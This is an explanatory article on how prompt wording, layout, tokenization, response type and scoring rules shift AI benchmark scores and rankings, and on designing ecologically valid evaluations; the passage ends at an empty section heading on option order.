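# Input format bias in AI benchmarks and the design of ecologically valid evaluations

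## What goes into a benchmark score besides ability

People measure and compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks and a procedure for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks test language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This lets them answer questions, write code or operate other software. The result of a benchmark is usually one number, such as the percentage of questions a model got right, and leaderboards rank models by it.

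A benchmark score depends on both what the model can do and how the evaluator presents the questions. The same question can be text or an image, with or without answer options. Input format bias occurs when such choices help some models more than others. An evaluation is ecologically valid if its results hold where people actually use the system. Input format affects ecological validity because the format of a test is often quite different from the format of real use.

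### From the data file to the leaderboard

*Your First Task*, the beginner's guide to the research group EleutherAI's open-source testing tool lm-evaluation-harness, uses the example question "What is the capital of France?" Any current model can answer this, so if an answer is marked wrong, the cause is almost certainly something other than ignorance.

In the data file, the question is one row of a table, with columns for the question, the options (Berlin, Madrid, Paris, London) and the correct answer. Such a row is an *item*, meaning one question or task in a benchmark, such as a bug to fix in a coding benchmark. By this point the benchmark's author has already chosen which questions to include, how to word them, which wrong options to offer and what to accept as right. Some of the wording is also accidental. One sample item in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, another open-source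 testing tool, comes from a test of whether a model can follow a character's false beliefs. It includes the sentence "The boots is in the bathtub", so the model has to read a grammatical error that has nothing to do with false beliefs.

Next, software inserts the row into a *prompt template*, the fixed text and layout that surrounds every item. The guide's template consists of the word "Question:", the question, the four lettered options, and the word "Answer:". A template could instead leave out the options, put a few solved examples first, or add an instruction to reason before answering. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Prompt Formats*, changing one word in the command switches the same data between multiple choice, a text for the model to complete, and a question with a free answer.

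Evaluators don't agree on a prompt template even for tests with a simple format. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, lists the templates that four software libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. EleutherAI's template ends with "Let's think step by step". OpenAI's two libraries use different templates. One includes an instruction to think step by step and specifies the exact form of the last line, while the other only includes an instruction to give the letter at the end. The template from the chip company Groq specifies the form of the last line but has no step-by-step instruction.

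Before a language model receives a prompt, software cuts it into *tokens*, chunks of characters that the model handles as single units. "Paris" may be one token, while a rare surname may be four, and models from different developers can cut the same text in different places. Chat models also need markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. Somebody has to decide even the spacing around the text. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* explains that when the tool adds these markers, it drops the space it otherwise puts before the answer.

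The author also picks a *modality*, the channel of input or output, such as text, image or speech. The question about France could be typed text, a photograph of an exam paper or a recorded voice. Sometimes the models limit the choice. The leaderboard described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a test on long PDF documents. Every model gets the text of the pages, and models that accept images generally get pictures of the pages as well.

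The prompt then reaches the model through a *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it input, keeps its history, gives it tools and carries out its actions. For the question about the capital of France, the harness does little more than send the prompt and collect the reply. It does far more for an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the harness controls what the model sees at each step, how its tool calls run, what follows an error, when to condense a long history and when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from an evaluation harness, which runs, records and grades the test (lm-evaluation-harness is an example). Without a qualifier, "harness" here means the software around the model.

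Even a single question requires the evaluator to choose some settings. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each token, and an output limit caps the length of the reply. Unless the developer recommends another value, Artificial Analysis uses a temperature of 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It limits ordinary models to 16,384 output tokens and lets reasoning models produce as many as their developers permit. These choices are sensible, but they mean that the two kinds of model are tested under different settings.

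The *response type* is the kind of answer required, which can be a letter, a free answer, a number or an action such as booking a flight. lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* describes two ways of getting a letter. The software can let the model write and then look for a letter in the text. It can also have the model write nothing, and instead read the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and take the highest. With the second method, the model can't ramble or refuse, but it also can't work through the problem in writing. This method requires access to those probabilities, which the tool can't get through the usual chat interfaces. An author who insists on it has to leave out models that offer only such an interface or test them another way.

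The *scoring rule* is the procedure that marks a model's output right or wrong. It includes any parser, a small program that searches the reply for the answer. If the model writes "That would be Paris, option C" and the parser looks only for a line of the form "Answer: C", the item counts as wrong. *Lessons from the Trenches* (2024) uses the name "Key Problem" for the underlying difficulty that people and models can express the same idea in many different wordings. A benchmark designer can require an exact match, accept a list of variants, or have a second language model judge whether the answer fits. When the task is to carry out an action, the rule can ignore the model's words and check the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but it is scored on whether the reservation exists in the database.

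A benchmark score also depends on how the evaluator combines the results. Suppose a model gets an item right three times in four, and the evaluator gives it three tries. If one success is enough, the model passes with a probability of 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three tries must succeed, the probability is 0.75³, or about 42%. A leaderboard may then combine several benchmarks, in which case the overall score also depends on the weight given to each.

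Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole path as one nested function:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

A benchmark score S depends on the dataset D, the prompt P, the running of the model m (I), the extraction and scoring of its answers (E), and the averaging (A). The leaderboard lists S next to the model's name, although the model enters at only one of these five steps.

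### Format effects and format bias

*Format* is everything about how an item is presented and answered that is not part of the ability under test. In a geography test, the rule that the last line must read "Answer: C" is format. But in IFBench, a benchmark of how precisely models follow instructions, obeying such a rule is the ability being tested. No single list of format features therefore works for all benchmarks, and a benchmark's author has to say what it should measure before identifying which features are format.

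A *format effect* is any change in a model's score caused by a change of format. If every model loses ten points when the answer options are removed, that is a format effect. *Format bias* is a format effect that differs between models, so the format favors some models over others.

| | Multiple choice | Free answer | Loss without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Model B | 74% | 70% | 4 points |
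| A's lead over B | +6 points | −10 points | 16 points |

Both models do worse without options, so the format affects both. A drops 20 points, from 80 to 60, while B drops only 4, from 74 to 70. The bias is the difference between these drops, which is 16 points. The ranking flips because the bias is larger than A's original 6-point lead. With a bias of 5 points, A would have stayed ahead by 1 point.

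Had B also lost 20 points and fallen to 54%, the format effect would have been large and the bias zero. A would lead by 6 points either way. A person who only wants to know which model is better could then ignore the format, while a person who wants to know how often the models are right could not. (With real models, part of any such difference may be chance, since a benchmark has a limited number of items.)

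We can't tell from the 16-point gap which format is fair. The answer options may inflate A's score, or the parser for free answers may misread A's style. A may also be good at recognising a right answer and poor at producing one, in which case the two columns measure somewhat different abilities and the gap is partly real. A format can be biased even when both models are treated the same, as A and B were when they received the same options in the same layout.

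This is why identical conditions are not enough to make a comparison fair, and why evaluators disagree about how far to adapt a test to each model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, takes a middle position. It recommends grading every model the same way without exception, but says that how uniform the prompts should be depends on the evaluation's purpose, because a model's result on a prompt that suits it badly is poor evidence of what it could do.

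### Hidden ability and apparent ability

Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a test, from *competence*, the ability the test is meant to measure. A pupil who knows the capital of France but accidentally ticks the wrong box has the competence but not the performance. Finding the right box is an *auxiliary demand*, something the task requires besides the ability being tested. Benchmarks contain many such demands, such as reading a blurry chart in a test of economics or producing flawless computer notation in a test of medical knowledge.

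When a model fails at an auxiliary demand, the format hides an ability. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, describes a model that works through a mathematical problem step by step and reaches the output limit before writing the final number. The parser finds no answer, so the model gets the same score as one that cannot do mathematics. Agents can fail in a similar way. If the instructions say to write a script but not where to save it, and the tests check one particular folder, a sound script saved in another folder fails.

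A format can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing is right a quarter of the time, so a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest should score 60 + 40/4 = 70%. Shortcuts can raise the score further. For example, if the right option tends to be the longest, a model can do well by choosing long options. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists such accidental patterns among the reasons benchmarks overstate ability.

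In the invented table, the lettered format may be inflating A's score while hiding part of B's ability. If the free answers show what each model knows, guessing should lift A from 60% to 70%. A scores 80%, so the other 10 points must come from something else, perhaps ruling out silly options or using a shortcut. Guessing should lift B from 70% to 77.5%, but B scores only 74%, which suggests that something about the lettered format hinders it.

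*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A geography test in which the longest option is always correct has low construct validity. *Ecological validity*, in current usage, is the degree to which test results hold in the conditions where a system is used. A well-made quiz on capitals could measure geographical knowledge accurately but still be a poor predictor of how well a travel assistant serves customers who type half-sentences with spelling mistakes. One remedy is *representative design*, the psychologist Egon Brunswik's principle that test situations should be sampled from the environment the conclusion is about. For the travel assistant, that would mean drawing test questions at random from those its customers ask.

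### Who relies on the scores

Leaderboard readers mostly don't see these steps. When NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited business decision-makers and procurement specialists to respond as well as engineers. A procurement specialist who needs a system to write replies to customers, but has only the multiple-choice scores, would choose Model A, which is 10 points worse at answering freely.

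For regulators, underestimating a model's abilities may be a worse mistake than overestimating them. If a test for a dangerous skill cuts the model off too early, or uses default settings that suit it badly, the model looks safer than it is. An inflated score can also do harm, by bringing restrictions on a model that doesn't warrant them or giving credit to a safety feature that doesn't work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results carry over to real conditions.

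Forecasters use benchmark scores to plot trends, and a change of format can alter the trend even when the models stay the same. If a benchmark dropped its answer options between one year and the next, an unchanged Model A would fall from 80% to 60%. A better harness can likewise raise the score of an unchanged model. Zhang and colleagues point out that people interpret the same agent score as a fact about the model, a sign of the field's progress and a prediction about a product. They consider only the product interpretation well defined, since a product includes its harness. Even that interpretation seems safe only if the buyer runs the model in the same harness used for the benchmark.

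## Prompt wording and layout

A prompt template can label the answer options A to D or 1 to 4, and put them on separate lines or on one line with commas. A person taking the test would hardly notice the difference, but it changes the sequence of tokens a language model receives, which can change its answer. The effect on the score ranges from a fraction of a point to more than 70 points, depending on the model, the kind of change and how the evaluator reads the answers.

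### How a bracket can change an answer

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on multiple-choice visual question answering (VQA), in which models answer questions about pictures. They kept the pictures and questions the same but used 48 text formats, combining four kinds of option label (uppercase letters, lowercase letters, numbers or Roman numerals), four kinds of punctuation attached to the label, and three separators between options (comma, semicolon or line break). They also rotated the options, so a habit of choosing the first one could not explain the results.

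Model rankings often changed with the format. On A-OKVQA, one of the five datasets, LLaVA-OV ranked second to last in one format and first in another, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points. One format had lowercase letters in double brackets on separate lines, and the other had uppercase letters with dots, separated by commas. Rankings were much steadier on another dataset, HRBench-4K.

Much of the difference comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens for a particular model. Some tokenizers cut "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the model has to reply with a token, "A", that never appeared among the options it read. In formats that fused the label and bracket this way, LLaVA-1.5 lost an average of 43 points, LLaVA-OV 31 and Qwen2-VL 18. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL lost nothing, so they had apparently learned to treat the fused token as an A. Gemma-3, whose tokenizer never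 fused the two, varied least in accuracy. A benchmark that writes its options as "(A)", as the widely used image benchmark MMMU does, therefore places an auxiliary demand on some models but not others.

Labels can matter even when the tokenizer keeps them whole. To answer, the model has to copy one label from the prompt using attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Rosenthal and colleagues measured the gap in attention between the top two labels. Label sets with a wider gap also had higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93 on each of two datasets. This is suggestive at best, since each correlation rests on only four or five label sets. Familiarity doesn't fully explain which labels work. The names of Greek letters, which are rare as option labels, did better than numbers and Roman numerals in both models tested.

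Training models on varied formats has had mixed results in reducing their sensitivity to format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that models became more accurate and more robust as the number of templates in their training data grew, though each extra template helped less. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tried a less compute-intensive kind of training that adjusts only a small part of the model. Mixing formats in the training data made accuracy significantly steadier in only one of eight models.

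### The 76-point spread

The best-known result on prompt layout comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent formats by keeping the field names, such as "Passage" and "Answer", and varying their capitalisation, the punctuation after them, the spacing and the numbering of options. They applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, mostly with Llama 2 and Falcon models, and always included one or five solved examples in the prompt.

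The study estimates each model's *spread*, the difference in accuracy between its best and worst formats. Running every format on every item would take too much computation, so the study uses a multi-armed bandit search, which tries formats on small batches of items and returns more often to the promising ones. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst.

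With just ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the maximum was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Since 4% is far below chance, the colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

The best format for one model was often a poor one for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, the trailing model led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. Evaluators also could not find a good format by gradual improvement. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes to a format in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did about a third of the time, as expected by chance.

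They also found that a simple classifier could use LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before its first word of output to identify which of ten formats the prompt had used, with at least 98% accuracy on every task analysed. The spread tended to be larger when the classifier could separate the formats more easily, although the correlation was moderate.

A spread of 76 points is an extreme case, and the measured spread grows as researchers try more formats. Newer and larger models have much smaller spreads. Seleznyov and colleagues used a similar set of formats and found average spreads of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 on ten tasks. On the same tasks, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had spreads of 16 and 19 points. Even the two large models had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks, enough to reorder a close leaderboard. Taking a majority vote over several formats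 reduced the large models' average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, revised October 2026) reports a broader test of eight models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. It used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. It also tested two of the open-weight models on programming tasks (HumanEval) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

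The changes fall into four groups:

- **Word-level changes** introduce typos, delete words such as "the" and "of", add spaces, or split and merge words.
- **Padding** puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Augmentation** adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrasing** changes the words, the sentence structure or both.

A language model checked whether the questions were still answerable in 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes. It found only five in which the change had damaged crucial information.

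This table shows average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, without solved examples in the prompt, for six of the models:

| Model | Unchanged | Typos | Quotation marks | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 64.7% | 73.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 77.9% |
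| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 59.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 21.9% | 45.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the largest drop in the table, losing 21.6 points with quotation marks, which corresponds to the paper's headline figure of about 21%. Format bias also changes how models compare. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 8B are practically tied on the unchanged questions, but Claude leads by almost 15 points with quotation marks. Quotation marks barely affect GPT-5's score, but changing the sentence structure lowers it by more than 5 points, compared with less than half a point for Claude.

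Some of the changes are harsher than they sound. The default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most users produce. On HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to under 1%, because the model copied split words into its programs, which then no longer ran. Spacing is part of a program's content, so it seems wrong to call this a harmless change of format.

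Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models and counts any swap, even between two models that were nearly tied. Rank correlation measures how closely the new order matches the original, with 1 meaning they are identical. Without solved examples, typos gave an average correlation of 0.82, close to the 0.83 that would result if first and second place, third and fourth, and fifth and sixth all swapped. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

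### Splitting the variance

A benchmark score of 70% could mean that the model always gets the same 70% of items right, or that many of its answers depend on the wording. To separate these cases, Romanou and colleagues record for every item and every version of the prompt whether the model was right (Y = 1) or wrong (Y = 0). They then split the variance of these results:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

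D is the item and P is the prompt version. The first term on the right measures how much average accuracy differs between items, and so reflects item difficulty. The second measures how much results for the same item vary between prompt versions. Its share of the total is the *brittleness score*.

Suppose a model answers four items, each in several versions. It always gets one right, always gets one wrong, and gets each of the other two right in half of the versions. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The items' average scores are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.125. The remaining 0.125 comes from answers that flip between versions. This is half of the total variance, so the brittleness score is 50%.

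Most of the open-weight models were at roughly this level, and the two commercial models were above 25%. But a model can have a high brittleness score and still have a stable benchmark score. If a model always gets 98 of 100 items right and gets the other two right half the time, its accuracy stays close to 99%. Flips still account for about half of the variance, because there is so little variance. This may partly explain why MMLU, on which many models now do well, has one of the highest brittleness scores among the benchmarks.

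The biggest limitation is that the researchers ran each version of each prompt only once. Models can give different answers to an identical prompt, and a single run can't separate this randomness from the effect of the wording. The researchers therefore treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. Some of the changes in ranking could also be due to chance.

GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not apply when it can reason longer about a garbled question. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three word-level changes shrank only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

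### How much of the effect comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that crude scoring causes much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which differed in their instructions, option labels and requests for an answer. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the four open-weight models both from the probabilities of the options and by having a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the written replies.

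On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the researchers used probabilities. When they used the judge instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point, and the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the same four models.

The improvement was smaller on OpenbookQA, where the correlation for those four models rose from 0.42 to 0.74, and on GPQA-Diamond, where it rose from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper also gives judge-based figures of about 0.9 or more for these benchmarks, but those figures include three commercial models, and adding clearly stronger models makes any ranking look more stable.

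A judge is not always necessary. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a parser that recognises equivalent expressions gave the same rank correlation as the judge, 0.96. Judges also have their own prompts, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how rewording those prompts affects the judges' scores.

Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of the answers. For 73% of questions, the model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. On GPQA-Diamond, the figure was only 52%. The template therefore changed the outcome for many individual questions, even though gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average.

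These findings conflict with Brittlebench less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues changed the template but left the questions intact. A judge can recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form, but it can't help a model that misread a question because of typos or padding. The two papers' tests are most similar on paraphrasing, where their results mostly agree. Without solved examples in the prompt, no kind of paraphrase in Brittlebench lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 or any open-weight model by more than about 1.2 points, though GPT-5 lost up to 5.7.

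Scoring probably inflates some of the effects Brittlebench reports. The models could reason freely, but the parser accepted only a letter inside a specified answer tag. With solved examples in the prompt, quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Random guessing would score at least about 20% on these benchmarks, so the model must often have failed to give a valid letter in the right place.

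Claude's results also suggest that unreadable answers explain part of the drop in scores and that a real effect remains. The 2.8-point drop mentioned above comes from an analysis that left out questions where the software could not extract an answer. In the main results, the same three changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points. The comparison is loose because the two analyses weight the benchmarks differently. The obvious next step would be to have a judge rescore Brittlebench's outputs, which neither paper does.

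Reading probabilities can also be the more stable method. For the same Gemma 2 9B, Seleznyov and colleagues found that accuracy varied by about 3 points either way when they used probabilities, and by 32 when they required an exact match with the generated text. Their prompts contained two solved examples, which may have shown the model what kind of answer to give.

### Synonyms that change the question

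Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared the effects of synonyms and changes in sentence structure on 23 models. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, while changes in sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. The authors conclude that models rely more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language.

Another possible explanation is that much of the 7.7-point loss came from replacing technical terms. In one of their own examples, the rewriting model changed "Hierarchy of needs", the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, to "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so a psychology student could stumble over the new version too. By comparison, Brittlebench's lexical paraphrases, which human raters mostly judged to be good, lowered the scores of seven of the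 eight models by less than a point. Replacing technical terms would also help explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, since the change makes little difference to a model that doesn't know the original term.

The MMLU results show a large format effect with little format bias. Most models lost between 7 and 10 points, so the ranking hardly changed. Kendall's tau, a measure based on how many pairs of models keep their order, was 0.98 between the original and new rankings. Rankings were less stable on SQuAD, a reading test, and AMEGA, a test of clinical advice, where tau was between 0.87 and 0.93. On SQuAD, changing the sentence structure moved GPT-OSS-120b from 14th place to 9th.

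Careful rewording seems to matter less for stronger models. *CombEval* (2026) compares counting problems written from a template with natural-language versions verified by a solver. Average accuracy on the two versions was similar for all models, but the weaker ones, which included GPT-5.1, more often got one version right and the other wrong. In *MemToC* (2026), which tests what models do when a tool contradicts their existing knowledge, three wordings of the same question shifted results by 7 to 15 points and reversed rankings. The models named there are much smaller, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

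### No layout suits every model

Layout matters more when the prompt is very long. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. Five models answered questions about it from excerpts of up to 512,000 tokens. The same facts appeared as plain text, prose, a table, or markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists.

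Up to about 64,000 tokens, nearly every answer was right in all four layouts. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other three. Plain text used the fewest tokens, so length can't explain the gap. But at 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, recalling 87% of the facts, compared with 67% for both markdown and prose. In about three quarters of its wrong answers with markdown, Sonnet replied that it had insufficient information. Each recall percentage comes from 20 questions asked three times, so a single question is worth 5 percentage points and the smaller differences mean little.

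In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models long lists of rules for writing an essay. At 40 rules, four of the five models followed prose instructions about as well as plain-text ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed fewer of the rules when they were written in prose, a drop of 18 percentage points, and often wrote out part of its rule-checking instead of the essay.

An evaluator can't solve the problem by using one model's best template for all models. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the best template was the same across models on only about 30% of datasets. Choosing a separate format for each model isn't reliable either. Rosenthal and colleagues picked each model's best format on one dataset and used it on others. This prevented some of the worst failures, but accuracy was often slightly lower than with those datasets' standard formats.

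## Response types and scoring rules

Scores usually fall when answer options are removed from a benchmark. In several studies from 2025 and 2026 they fell by 10 to 40 points, and in some of these studies the models' ranking also changed.

Every response type requires something besides knowing the answer, and most can also help a model that doesn't know it. (JSON, in the fourth row, is a notation that stores data in named fields.)

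| Response type | What it requires besides the answer | What can help a model that lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a letter | Matching the answer to an option and giving its letter | Guessing, elimination, patterns in the options |
| Comparing option probabilities | Giving the right option a higher probability than the others | Wrong options with unlikely wording |
| Free answer | Being specific enough for the grader | A lenient grader |
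| Fixed structure, such as JSON | Correct punctuation and field names, with no extra text | Field names that hint at the answer |
| Running code | A program that runs and returns the right quantity | An interpreter that does the arithmetic |

### Answering without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested how well a model can answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items. It got 41% right on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, where chance is 10%. It got 51% right on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark about images, without seeing the question or the image.

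Adding wrong options to a benchmark doesn't necessarily lower the classifier's score. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra ones. The score expected from random guessing fell from 25% to 10%, but the classifier did slightly better than the 39% it scored on MMLU. Machine-written wrong options probably have a style that a classifier can learn. Cleaning up a benchmark can also fail to lower the score. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a short description continues, and the classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

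These figures show what a model could get from the options, which may be more than models actually do get, because the classifier was trained specifically to answer from the options alone. Without that training, the same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options. A model that can also see the question may not use this shortcut at all.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching* as a remedy. The model receives only the question and writes a free-form answer. A second language model then receives the question, this answer and the correct answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging without the correct answer, which requires working out whether the reply is true.

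To test the method, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer hard problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. A rule-based program can check free answers to these problems, which gave the researchers a true grade for each item, and a multiple-choice version of the problems also exists. They measured how well each scoring method agreed with the true grades using Scott's π:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which the two verdicts agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

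| Scoring method | Agreement with true grades (π) |
|---|---|
| Comparing option probabilities, with only the question in the prompt | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging the free answer without the correct one | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching the free answer to the correct one | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matching the free answer to the correct one | 0.98 |

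In 85% of the cases where multiple choice gave the wrong result, it marked the model correct on a problem that the model couldn't solve without answer options. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43 because it scored many individual items incorrectly.

The true grades here are grades of free-form answers, so 0.26 means that multiple choice is a poor measure of the ability to write them. It may still be a good measure of the ability to recognise a correct one.

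People graded free answers by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where no program can check the answers. Small matching models agreed with the graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other. Some rankings changed when models had to answer freely. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Chat models such as GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The researchers suggest that developers optimise these chat models for conversation, which seems plausible, though the study doesn't test it.

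Answer matching doesn't work for every question. For example, "Which of the following is true?" can't be answered without the list of options. After the researchers removed questions that were too vague or had several right answers, less than half of the two datasets remained, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of the questions. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving several answers at once.

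Matching seems harder in specialist fields. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's grading of free answers with that of medical experts. Agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to Scott's π. The experts penalised wrong terminology and errors in unnecessary additions, while the model relied more on overlap with the official answer.

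### When the ranking changes

Three studies from 2026 asked models the same questions with and without answer options, and their results differ. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about that day's BBC stories. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 87% with five options to about 71% without them. The chatbots' ranking was the same whichever of three language models graded the free answers.

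There was still some format bias. Without the answer options, Grok 4 lost 13 points and GPT-4o mini lost 22, so the options helped GPT-4o mini by 9 points more. The ranking stayed the same because the chatbots' scores were already far apart, ranging from 69% to 96% on multiple choice in the main two-week test.

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between models. The paper introduces AtmosCoder-Bench, in which models answer questions about the atmosphere by writing programs. To compare formats, the researchers used 670 multiple-choice problems from the older AtmosSci-Bench. Models either chose among four options or wrote a program that computed the answer. The researchers corrected for guessing by converting each multiple-choice accuracy p to (p − 1/4)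 / (1 − 1/4). They also accepted computed answers within 20% of the right value, so that rounding could not explain the gap.

| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Computed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 points |

DeepSeek V4 Flash beats GPT-5.5 by 8 points when the questions include answer options, but loses by 7 when the models have to compute the answer without them. The responses suggest that this is partly because models often calculated a value that was far off and then chose the nearest option, sometimes after writing that their own result wasn't on the list.

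Part of the gap comes from errors in the older benchmark, where the audit flagged defective answer keys in 19 of 67 problem templates. Excluding those templates reduced the gap to between 12 and 27 points, which is why the paper gives an overall range of 12 to 39 points for the inflation. Writing a program is also an auxiliary demand, although capable models did about equally well in prose and in code on AtmosCoder-Bench.

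In medicine, answer options sometimes made questions harder. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) gave seven AI systems difficult cases from real patients, mostly with X-rays or scans. Six cases appeared both as multiple-choice and as free-answer questions, which gave 42 pairs of verdicts. The verdicts differed in 16 pairs. In ten of these, the system passed only with a free answer, and in the other six, only with options. One case about the cervical spine accounts for six of the ten, because all seven systems passed it as a free-answer question but only one passed it as multiple choice.

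The researchers graded only one run per case, so some of the flipped verdicts could be chance, as with Brittlebench. They conclude that the format effect is real because the confidence interval for the share of flips excludes zero, but this doesn't follow from single runs. The scoring also differed between formats. A multiple-choice answer passed only if both the option and the reasoning were right, while a free answer passed if it amounted to acceptable care. Still, six flips in the same direction on one case are hard to attribute to chance.

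### Option order and sample answers

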